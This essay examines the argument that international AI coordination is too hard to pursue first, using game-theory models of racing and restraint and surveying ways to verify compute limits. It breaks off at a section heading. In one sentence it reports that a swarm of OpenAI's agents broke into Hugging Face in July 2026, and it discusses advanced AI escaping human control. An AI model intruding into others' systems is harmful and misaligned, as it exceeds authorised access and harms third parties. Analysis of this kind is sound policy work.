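# The argument that international AI coordination is too hard to pursue first

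## What the sceptics claim

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement by which states limit, slow or inspect AI development, or inform each other about it. Such arrangements range from a hotline for reporting accidents to a worldwide halt. Calls for coordination come largely from people who fear that AI systems far more capable than humans could escape human control and possibly kill everyone. Many who share that fear think no agreement strong enough to reduce the danger will arrive in time, so people who want to help should do other work first, above all technical research on making AI systems safe.

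Coordination scepticism is a view held by people who already worry about losing control of AI. Someone who finds that worry silly has a simpler reason to reject a treaty. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, sets that reason aside in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He wants objections that still stand once a person accepts that, in some realistic scenarios, humanity survives only if AI development slows down.

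### Coordination, pauses and alignment

Proposals for coordination differ widely in ambition. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes countries agreeing to limit the size of new training runs, the large computations that produce a model from data. The limit could be mild enough only to slow progress or strict enough to stop it. A pause is an agreed stop to the development of more capable AI, for a set time or until a condition is met. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the word "Halt" for a global moratorium on dangerous development and deployment, but grants that the United States might find it easiest to begin with a domestic one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the most ambitious of the three, drafts an agreement to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning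 AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

The sceptical argument is about agreements between states, and it doesn't automatically apply to other kinds of restraint. Carlsmith's term "capability restraint" covers any deliberate slowing, stopping or steering of AI development for the sake of safety, including a single company using its lead over competitors to do safety work, or a government regulating the companies on its own soil. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) goes further, counting a general fall in AI funding, or a shift of researchers from riskier projects to safer ones, as slowing down dangerous AI. But the limits of these alternatives fairly quickly bring back the question of international agreement. A company that slows down alone has only as much time as its lead gives it, and a national law leaves foreign developers free to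 carry on. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation, because national governments already exist to solve coordination problems that private companies won't solve by themselves. He treats international restraint as the hardest case, and no body plays an equivalent role between states.

Alignment is the technical work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. Researchers train models on human judgements of their answers, study the computations inside them, and test them for dangerous behaviour. This work appeals to sceptics about treaties mainly because a laboratory can start it immediately, without a foreign government's consent. But it takes time, which a pause would provide. Carlsmith makes this the basic case for restraint, and thinks it holds even if AI systems end up doing most of the alignment research.

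"Alignment first" is a claim about how to use the next researcher, grant or meeting with a minister. On a mild reading, most effort goes to technical work while a few people keep preparing for agreements, and on a strict reading, work on agreements is postponed. Advocates of restraint also have a strict version, in which the AI safety community should more or less give up on technical progress and campaign for a slowdown. Carlsmith rejects that version, although he supports significant effort on restraint.

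### Four claims that people run together

"It will never happen" is often shorthand for several different complaints.

One sceptical claim is that states will not reach an agreement. Another is that an agreement might fail to restrain AI development, because signatories might cheat in secret or withdraw when it suits them, and countries that never signed might press ahead. Carlsmith points out that the two claims are connected, since governments that expect a regime to fail have less reason to set it up.

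A third complaint is that an agreement that worked would do harm. Carlsmith worries most here that international enforcement tends to concentrate power, and that an agreement could unwisely cede ground to authoritarian regimes. If safe superintelligence would save lives, delaying it would also mean more deaths. To estimate this harm roughly, he notes that about 0.75% of living people die each year and assumes a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence removed both, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks delay could quite easily achieve this for some years, but perhaps not for decades.

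The last complaint is that effort spent on seeking an agreement is wasted.

The sceptical case consists of the political forecast, the doubt about effectiveness and the charge of wasted effort. The claim that coordination would do harm is a separate objection, and the same evidence can weaken the sceptical case while strengthening this one. If inspectors discovered a cheap and reliable way to monitor every large data centre in the world, a sceptic ought to become more hopeful about treaties, but someone who fears that the enforcement machinery would make permanent tyranny more likely ought to become more alarmed, because that machinery would now be more practical. Some opponents of a pause think both that a global pause is very unlikely and that it would be bad on balance, so convincing them that a deal is feasible would not end their opposition.

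### The argument, premise by premise

With the claim of harm put to one side, the sceptical case runs as follows.

1. An agreement that substantially reduces the danger needs the United States and China.
2. The incentives of both countries favour racing over restraint.
3. Neither can check the other's compliance well enough.
4. Distrust between them blocks a deal even where a deal would benefit both.
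5. Dangerous AI will arrive sooner than a treaty can.
6. Therefore effort belongs first in work that does not depend on a deal.

The word "needs" in the opening premise doesn't distinguish voluntary agreement from coercion. For Carlsmith, a key question is whether both countries would sign up voluntarily, but he also considers a coalition led by one of them that uses inducements and threats to get the other to join. He warns against equating the chance of international restraint with the chance of purely voluntary agreement. Coercion, however, could lead to war between great powers.

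Incentives, checking and distrust are different obstacles, and any one of them could prevent a useful deal if it were severe enough. An advocate of coordination who shows that both countries would gain from restraint still has to explain how each would know that the other was complying, and why two suspicious governments would trust that method. But none of these obstacles is fixed. Governments change, inspection methods improve, and an accident can alter what the public will accept. The sceptic therefore needs the premise about time, because without it the sensible response to a hard negotiation would be to begin early.

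Even if we grant all five premises, the conclusion about priorities doesn't quite follow. It also depends on an unlisted assumption that the alternative work would achieve more per unit of effort in the time available. If alignment is also unlikely to succeed before dangerous AI arrives, the five premises show that the situation is bad but give little guidance on what to do. Grace's complaint that people hold the two projects to different standards has force because the argument leaves out this comparison.

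### Tractability and the chance of success

The missing assumption is about tractability, which is how much progress an added unit of effort produces. People often conclude that a project is intractable because it will probably fail, but added effort can still improve its chances.

In an invented example, a treaty has a 5% chance of coming about and would cut the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. Another ten million dollars of work would raise that chance to 6%, for an expected gain of one hundredth of 20 points, or 0.2 points. An alignment programme would bring the same 20-point cut and has a 50% chance of success, which the same ten million dollars would raise to 50.5%, for an expected gain of 0.1 points. The money therefore does twice as much good when spent on the treaty, even though the treaty is ten times less likely to succeed. In symbols, if V(e) is the expected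 reduction in risk from e units of effort, tractability is the slope dV/de, while the chance of full success is one factor in V.

The example is no argument for treaties, since different made-up numbers would reverse the result. But it does show that sceptics can't call the effort wasted just because agreement is unlikely. They must also show that working on it barely changes the odds. There are decent reasons to think so. If a deal depends on two governments and its advocates can influence neither, extra advocacy may change nothing. Carlsmith doesn't share the sceptics' conclusion, but he adds a consideration on their side. He argues that restraint depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions, so it is plausibly harder than alignment to speed up with large amounts of automated AI labour. That difference could matter a great deal if AI systems soon do much of the world's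 research.

Partial success complicates the calculation, because V should include every outcome that helps, not only complete success. Grace suspects a habit of treating a temporary delay as no delay, and a regulation that misses some dangerous projects as worthless. She admits this may be unfair.

### Who holds the view, and how strongly

Grace's essay remains a good record of what people in AI safety circles were saying before the subject became respectable. She set down three reasons against slowing AI from a post by the blogger Scott Alexander. Safety advocates would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, leaving the race to others; coordinating the whole world seems "wildly tricky"; and agitating for a slowdown would betray friends in the AI companies whose goodwill has strategic value. She then added seven she had heard elsewhere:

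- slowing down is futile, since everyone probably dies a few years later anyway;
- persuading enough people of the risk is absurdly ambitious;
- humanity can't simply never build powerful AI;
- fast progress is actually safer;
- particular ways of slowing down, such as avoiding work on AI capabilities, cost more than they gain;
- advanced AI would reduce other existential risks;
- regulators understand too little to regulate well.

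Only four of these ten belong to the sceptical case set out above: the difficulty of worldwide coordination, the difficulty of persuasion, futility, and the ignorance of regulators. The other six are about the downsides of slowing AI. Someone who had picked up the general view that slowing AI was a bad idea might easily have overestimated how much that view rested on doubts about feasibility.

Sceptics differ in how strong their claims are. Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected regulation to fail because voters, politicians and businesses all like scientific research and the jobs and cures that come from it. He thought the attempt would also turn AI researchers against safety researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, mainly doubted that restraint would work. In passages Grace collects, he argues that if the leading laboratories held back, a less careful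 one would destroy the world perhaps a year later, and that restraint by powerful actors only postpones the deadline unless hardware and software progress stops worldwide. His argument counts against partial measures but does not rule out very large ones. Carlsmith reports that by 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were citing the Allied mobilisation in the Second World War as an example of the scale of effort humanity can manage. Others who expect catastrophe think a treaty is far too weak for a threat this large, and that only something like a world government would be enough, which they consider nearly impossible.

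Advocates themselves accept a milder version of this claim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* presents a draft agreement but concedes that the United States and China are not yet worried enough to agree to a halt. Carlsmith calls the low likelihood of serious restraint one of his biggest concerns about strategies that centre on it. Both work on restraint anyway, so the two sides don't disagree about the political forecast, at least for the present.

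In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (April 2026) still described it as common wisdom that coordinating to avoid building more dangerous AI is incredibly hard, then asked what exactly the difficulty was supposed to be. She opposes this view, so her description is weak evidence of how widespread it is.

Surveys don't fill the gap. In the largest relevant one, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, about 15% of those they contacted. One question asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. Respondents were also told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the coordination problem. The answers therefore measure what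 researchers would like, and a respondent who thought a treaty impossible could consistently have picked "much slower". In the same survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority, twice the share who preferred slower progress. That is consistent with the sceptics' ordering, but equally consistent with respondents seeing no need to slow down.

Evidence from safety specialists is thinner. GovAI's *New Survey* collected answers from 51 experts in AI safety and governance, but its 50 statements concerned what companies building human-level AI should do. In the interviews behind *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), experts commonly named "advocating for an unhelpful pause" and the historical neglect of policy as a route to safety among the safety movement's mistakes, though there was no consensus on either. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence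 Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers. Twenty placed automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the group still disagreed about timelines and which forms of governance were appropriate.

According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both said that they would favour a slower pace but doubt that an international agreement is feasible. The paper recommends surveying American and Chinese experts, as a simple near-term step, on what the risks are and which methods would best address them. It predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority. A question about whether they think a deal is attainable would be worth adding.

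## Whether rival states have reason to agree

Sceptics usually defend the premise about incentives by comparing AI development to an arms race. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called hopes for a safety treaty fanciful. He argued that a government alarmed enough to take the danger seriously would also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good. The same belief that made a treaty attractive would therefore make breaking it attractive. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes this passage to reject it. The two sides disagree about what each government expects to gain or lose by racing, given what its rival does, which can be written compactly using game theory.

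### Three games

In the tables below, countries A and B each choose between restraint and racing. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher numbers are better.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

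State A does better by racing whatever state B does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, when both could have had 2. A promise to hold back would not change this, because each side gains by breaking it. To work, an agreement would need inspections that catch cheating and penalties that outweigh the gain from it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that no realistic commitment between states could alter the payoffs that much when survival is at stake.

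In a stag hunt, each side does best to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a rabbit each.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a trust dilemma describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. In a trust dilemma, both countries prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but a country that restrains itself while the other races gets the worst result. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither country gains by switching alone. An agreement therefore has to assure each country that the other will restrain itself too.

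In deadlock, at least one side prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. The table shows the case in which both do.

| Deadlock | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Perfect inspection would be useless in deadlock, because the countries don't want what the inspectors would be checking. One country with these preferences is enough to block a voluntary deal. The others would have to pay it, threaten it or change its mind.

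### The winner may be the AI

Grace argued against comparing AI development to an arms race in *Time* in 2023. In a classic arms race, one side can at least in theory get ahead and win. With AI, she wrote, the winner may be advanced AI itself, and then rushing can be the losing move. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists this danger alongside losing the race and provoking a conflict that might turn nuclear, both of which are familiar from earlier arms races.

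Grace's own analogy is a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that although sprinting might break the ice under everyone, he can probably sprint more carefully than Bob, who might try it.

She didn't claim that AI development must look like this. She said that which game it is depends on, among other things, how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one party's safety work protects everyone, and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster. She also pointed out that the players' payoffs can differ from society's. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people, but it matters a good deal to the researchers and investors involved.

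Carlsmith, drawing on Grace's earlier work, assigns probabilities to the outcomes of a race between two countries to build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a world order that your country leads. If the rival builds it first, there is a 60% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of a world order that the rival leads. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction is 10%, and the world that results if humanity survives is better than the rival-led order but worse than the one your country leads.

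We can find out which game this is by valuing extinction at 0, a country's own order at 1 and the rival's order at *v*. Carlsmith doesn't say where the shared order falls between *v* and 1. The calculation assumes the midpoint, (1 + *v*)/2, and gives each country an even chance of finishing first if both rush.

| Outcome for country A | Expected value | *v* = 0.5 | *v* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 0.9(1 + *v*)/2 | 0.675 | 0.45 |
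| Only A rushes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both rush | 0.25 + 0.2*v* | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Only B rushes | 0.4*v* | 0.2 | 0 |

If B restrains itself, A should do the same whenever 0.9(1 + *v*)/2 exceeds 0.5, which means whenever *v* exceeds about 0.11. A government that thinks a rival-led world is half as good as its own, or even a fifth as good, is therefore in a stag hunt. When *v* is below about 0.11, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, even if the government thinks a rival-led world is somewhat worse than extinction. It becomes deadlock only when *v* falls below −0.8.

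Using the midpoint makes the result harsher than necessary. If the shared order is worth more than about 0.56 for some other reason, restraint is the best reply to restraint even when *v* = 0. *The Manhattan Trap* finds a trust dilemma even though its illustration treats Chinese military dominance and loss of control over AI as equally bad for the United States.

B sees the same game only if it believes it is the safer developer, in which case one of the two countries is wrong. The example still works because governments act on what they believe.

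This result depends mostly on the 10% figure. With *v* at 0.5, racing is the better choice against a rival that holds back unless slowing down together brings the risk below one third. Someone who thinks extra time would barely help alignment should therefore expect a prisoner's dilemma even if they think superintelligence is extremely dangerous.

Suppose a government sees no risk at all, still puts *v* at 0.5, and counts a delay in the benefits as a loss of one tenth. Mutual restraint is worth 0.675 to it, the same as to the worried government in the table. But racing alone is now worth 1, and racing together is worth 0.75. This government is in deadlock and would turn down a deal, because even racing together is worth more to it than mutual restraint.

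### How much risk is enough

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same point with a different model. Not building is worth 0, winning with a controllable AI is worth *W*, losing to a rival's controllable AI costs as much as winning gains, and a winner who loses control brings a catastrophe worth *D*, a large negative number. If *q* is the chance that the winner loses control, then a country that builds alone can expect (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD*. That falls below zero, and the game turns from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, once *q* exceeds

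*q*\* = *W* / (*W* + |*D*|).

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, restraint makes sense once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The post responds to Hunter Ash, who argued earlier in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AI. A country can own nuclear weapons without using them, he argued, but in the safety advocates' view, building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if a country thinks the probability of doom is well above 50%. The formula gives a threshold that high only for someone who values victory at least as highly as they fear catastrophe.

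A commenter on the post observed that building superintelligence quickly could let an ageing leader live more or less indefinitely instead of dying. Such a leader could rationally accept risks that would be absurd for the country.

The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose, though fear of losing is what most people have in mind when they talk about a race. In Carlsmith's example too, *v* affects A's reply to a restrained rival only because it helps to set the value of the shared order. Fear of losing does, however, raise the amount of trust that restraint requires. With *v* at 0.5, A gains 0.175 by restraining itself if B does too, and loses 0.15 if B races, so restraint is the better choice once A thinks B is at least 46% likely to hold back. With *v* at 0.2, A needs to be 84% confident. The game is a stag hunt in both cases, but a treaty for the more fearful country would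 need far better inspections.

The case for restraint is stronger if two rushed projects are more dangerous than one. Both models so far assume that only the first AI to arrive matters. Carlsmith notes that failures on the two sides may not be fully correlated, so joining a race could add to the danger. In the extreme case, where the failures are independent and either one kills everybody, the chance of surviving a two-country race is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. With *v* at 0.5, A would then do better to stay out even if B raced, because joining is worth 0.15 and staying out is worth 0.2. The only stable outcome would be for both to go slowly.

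### A game that can end for good

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, another 2026 post, tries the harder task of showing that racing is the better strategy however dangerous superintelligence is. Its author says he takes the danger very seriously. The argument starts with the structure of the game, then turns to secrecy, and ends with a rule for choosing under uncertainty.

Countries can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect to keep playing it, a result that game theorists call the folk theorem. In the table for that game, a country that cheats gains 1 immediately, then loses 1 in every later round if its rival retaliates by racing from then on. Let *δ* be the weight a country gives to the next round compared with the present one. The future losses add up to *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so a country gains nothing overall by cheating if *δ* is at least one half.

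The post argues that the race to superintelligence differs because it has an absorbing state, a condition the game can enter but never leave. Above some level of capability, a country's lead compounds, and its rivals stop competing and give in. The first country to reach that level wins and faces no later rounds in which anyone could punish it. The author thinks this removes the basis of nuclear deterrence.

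The post states the mathematical condition for cooperation too strictly, requiring a positive probability that the game never ends. Patient players can still cooperate in a game with a 1% chance of stopping after each round, even though it is certain to end eventually. But the post also makes the better point that this game would end because a player chose to win, rather than at random.

If that is right, states don't need repeated rounds to discourage cheating, because a single round of a stag hunt doesn't reward it. The first commenter on the post wrote that AIs themselves might be the winners, in which case a country that defects loses along with everyone else and has no temptation to cheat early. A pause would improve the chance that there are any human winners.

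The author concedes that his model assumes a positive prize, and that the prize is a lottery if winning might bring devastation. But he says alignment risk makes a pause harder. Observers couldn't tell whether a rival was using its computers for alignment research or to cheat. The evidence gathered during a pause could look equally like progress and like failure, so a pause would lead to more disagreement about whether it was working. And the countries most likely to cheat would be the most reckless.

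These are serious difficulties for a treaty, but none of them shows that racing is better *however* dangerous superintelligence is. If A expects a 50% chance of extinction from its own success, being able to end the game for good tempts it much less. The point about recklessness does matter to A's choice, because it makes trusting the wrong rival more dangerous. If the point about evidence were true, it would matter most, because a pause that produced no usable knowledge wouldn't lower the risk to 10%, and the game would no longer be a stag hunt.

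A country also probably could not achieve AI dominance unopposed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which rivals respond to any bid for dominance with preventive sabotage. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, by the same writer as the pause post, attacked that idea with a payoff table in which an infinite prize made defection the dominant strategy. He has since called the infinite payoff a mistake and now treats the prize as enormous but finite. In any case, rivals can sabotage a bid only if they notice it in time, and he thinks nobody would.

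### Minimax regret

His reason is that a research programme could look exactly like ordinary AI development or safety work until it crossed the decisive threshold. Covert nuclear programmes leak evidence, so suspicion can build over years. He claims that covert AI programmes leak almost none, and that no monitoring scheme could distinguish compliance from cheating with enough certainty to convince every reasonable observer.

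How much inspectors could detect is a technical question, but even if the claim is true, it rules out only a degree of certainty that A may not need. According to the post, a pausing country must be confident that its rival's chance of cheating is very close to zero. But on Carlsmith's numbers with *v* at 0.5, A can tolerate up to a 54% chance of cheating. The post is much closer to the truth near the edge of the stag hunt, since at *v* = 0.12 A would need to be about 98% sure that its rival won't cheat.

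The author thinks A can't settle on any such probability, so he uses minimax regret, a rule that doesn't need one. Regret is the gap between the outcome of a choice and the outcome the best choice would have brought. Under minimax regret, a player chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the post, the worst case for a country that pauses is that its rival secretly wins and subordinates it forever. The worst case for a country that defects is that others catch it and respond with sanctions or military strikes, which is bad but limited. Pausing therefore carries the larger possible regret, so a country following the rule would defect.

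This list of worst cases leaves out extinction. Suppose A has no idea how dangerous a rushed superintelligence would be, so the risk from either country's rushing could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and keep Carlsmith's 10% risk for slow development. With *v* at 0.5, A's maximum regret from restraint is 0.5, which occurs if a reckless rival destroys everyone and A's own AI would have been safe. Its maximum regret from rushing is 0.675, which occurs if A destroys a world that patience would probably have saved. Under minimax regret, A should now choose restraint, and this holds for every *v* above 0.11.

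The purpose of a pause is to build superintelligence later at lower risk, so a country that pauses keeps most of its chance at a share of the prize. The author might reply that the prize is worth far more than the world as it is, but that is an objection to giving up superintelligence altogether, which a pause doesn't require.

The post also calls pausing "robustly dominated", but minimax regret can't establish that. A dominated option is worse than some alternative whatever the rival does. In a stag hunt, restraint is better than racing when the rival also holds back, so restraint isn't dominated, even where minimax regret recommends racing.

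The author's prediction that cooperation would unravel still holds up rather well. Each advance makes the threshold easier to reach, and every country knows that the others see this, so each has a reason to move now. This pressure is weak as long as a country that rushed would probably be destroyed by what it built. But the critic who raised extinction admitted that the temptation to race returns as people learn to build superintelligence safely. With *v* at 0.5 and the risk of slow development held at 10%, racing becomes the better response to restraint once a lone builder's risk drops below about a third. Partial success in alignment could therefore turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma while the remaining danger was still appalling. Enforcement of a pause would need to be strictest towards its end, when the public case for the pause looked weakest.

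The author tentatively suggests entangling American and Chinese development so thoroughly that no nation reaches the threshold alone. This is also an arrangement between states, and it works by changing their incentives.

### Which game the players think they are in

In June 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed requiring AI companies to spend a set share of their compute on safety work. The online discussion that followed turned to whether a global pause was feasible, and one participant argued that the answer depended on which game each player believes it is in. If every player sees a stag hunt and knows that the others do, a pause is trivial. If some see a prisoner's dilemma, the technical problem is to design a treaty that makes secret defection impossible. Players who see deadlock have no interest in a pause and would need other incentives to negotiate.

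He placed the US government in deadlock, though he noted that it has many competing voices and that he found President Trump hard to predict. He put AI companies in the prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, thought their employees were split across all three groups, and had no idea where to place China. On this view, the practical task is to get the US government out of deadlock and willing to spend heavily on a treaty. He thought this was probably infeasible for now because public hostility to AI is broad but shallow.

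This is one person's guess, and he offered it as one, but it is more useful than a general statement that incentives favour racing because it identifies what would have to change. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. That doesn't sound like a company in deadlock, but it fits a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma equally well, since a company in either would welcome a pause that bound its rivals.

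Some of the people leading the race hold beliefs that would put them in a stag hunt. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the risk "probably non-negligible" and Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that it isn't zero. At 10%, mutual restraint is stable for anyone who thinks catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as victory would be good. But company heads don't sign treaties, and a government whose officials put the risk at 0.1% could see the same payoffs as a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock.

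Incentives therefore favour racing for only some governments, depending largely on how dangerous they think superintelligence is and how much they expect time to help. Those beliefs can change within weeks. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a post from the following month, says that researchers who had recently sounded optimistic about alignment no longer did. Its author thought a pause or slowdown had become fairly likely. He had previously supported one, but a conversation with another researcher left him more wary of it.

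## Whether limits on computing power can be verified

Even in a stag hunt, a government will race if it can't verify whether its rival is holding back. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* claims that no monitoring scheme could distinguish compliance from cheating well enough to convince every reasonable observer, but an agreement may not need checks that good.

In the example built on Carlsmith's numbers, country A needed to be 46% confident that country B would hold back, or 84% if A was more afraid of losing. Suppose A initially thinks B is equally likely to cheat or hold back, and that inspectors would catch cheating with probability *d* and never falsely accuse B. After a clean report, A's confidence in B rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − *d*). Inspections that catch cheating 81% of the time would therefore be enough even for the more fearful A. If the game is barely still a stag hunt, so that A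 needs to be 98% sure, inspections would have to catch cheating about 98% of the time. Imperfect inspections can therefore support an agreement, provided A learns of cheating while it can still respond.

### Why proposals focus on chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, which requires chips, data centres and electricity. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to track, but chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that this supply chain is concentrated enough for inspectors to follow every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre. If tracking failed,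 governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today.

Large collections of chips are also conspicuous. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent in other models, draws about 10 megawatts day and night and needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, contrasts this with cyber weapons, which someone could build anywhere with a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware. The report puts the cost of training even a middling AI system at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

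*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early survey that sorts ten methods by whose cooperation each requires.

| Cooperation required | Methods |
|---|---|
| None from the suspected country | Satellite and other remote sensing; whistleblowers; energy monitoring; customs data; financial intelligence |
| The suspected country | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
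| Chip manufacturers | Chips that report their location; chips that report unauthorised use |

Most of the methods in the first row have long been used in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, routinely uses satellite images to test what governments tell it. The methods in the last row need more research, and Wasil and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how well some of them would work in practice. They expect every method to have weaknesses, so they would combine several to make up for the weaknesses of each.

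### Declaring and counting the chips

Under most proposals, each country would begin by declaring its AI chips, where they are and who owns them. A registry would give every chip a unique identifier, which could be a secret digital key built into the hardware. If occasional physical checks were enough, Harack and colleagues think the identifier might be as simple as glitter glued to the chip and photographed.

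A rough census of AI chips already exists, even without a treaty. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though it has identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster, and it is uncomfortably high. A good declaration would lower it, because the stock of chips is finite and any chip inspectors can account for can't be used in a hidden project.

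Inspectors would then compare the declaration with what is in the buildings. With millions of chips in service, they couldn't examine all of them often. Harack and colleagues propose that inspectors check each data centre's hardware at the outset and later re-examine small parts of it at random, after maintenance, or when another country demands it (a challenge inspection).

AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, warns that states have historically not invoked challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. It proposes an AI inspectorate modelled on the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. A monitoring network would trigger inspections automatically when it detected unusual computing activity, so no government would have to make an accusation. An agreement between the United States and China would need something like this more than most, since both are great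 powers.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compared 24 of the agency's tools with possible equivalents for AI. She assessed each one's technical difficulty, who would have to cooperate, who would want it and how long it would take. Of the three she discussed in detail, she gave the highest feasibility rating to a shared database of public information, such as company announcements, patent filings and shipping records. Independent researchers could build one without anybody's permission. She rated the feasibility of voluntary reporting by AI companies as medium and that of full hardware inventories, the equivalent of the lists of nuclear material that states must give the IAEA, as low.

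Krawec rated inventories low because no central body has the power to demand them, though a rival would learn far more from an inventory than from a database of press releases. An agreement could create that body, so the rating mainly shows how little of this work can happen before governments decide they want it.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Inspectors can only count the chips they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips into the monitored system, and finding hidden chips. Across eight published proposals, they found that keeping monitored chips within the rules received the most attention. They think finding hidden chips will fail first as limits become stricter.

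Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts. That figure comes from a test in which an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings, and their electricity use doesn't stand out either. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a site actively hidden by a government would have the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that the evidence is thin because they rely on one open-source analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do considerably better.

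How much this matters depends on the limit an agreement sets. A site with 10,000 H100s performs roughly 3.5 × 10²³ useful operations a day, if each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above quite different totals.

| Ban on training runs above | Time for a 10,000-chip site to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | About 3 days |
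| 10²⁵ operations | About 1 month |
| 10²⁷ operations | About 8 years |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the strictest of these limits and calls for monitoring clusters with as few as 16 H100s. Two looser proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. With current satellite methods, a government could be fairly confident that nobody was secretly breaking the looser limit at a single site, but it would have little confidence that nobody was breaking the strict one. Advocates of strict limits choose them because algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute that a dangerous system requires.

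Searching for hidden sites gets easier once governments track new chips, because no new chips reach those sites and inspectors need to look only for chips that left the factory before tracking began. This is a good argument for starting to track chips well before anybody negotiates a pause, since each year without tracking adds to the number that might later be missing.

People may notice violations that satellites miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, lists whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three of six layers of verification. Baker, Kulp and colleagues judge that each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully implemented. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about relying on staff, because a government with a secret project would employ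 loyal people and control who could talk to them. These programmes could still help, particularly against a project with a large workforce, but the lack of a witness is weak evidence that a small project doesn't exist.

### Checking what a declared site is running

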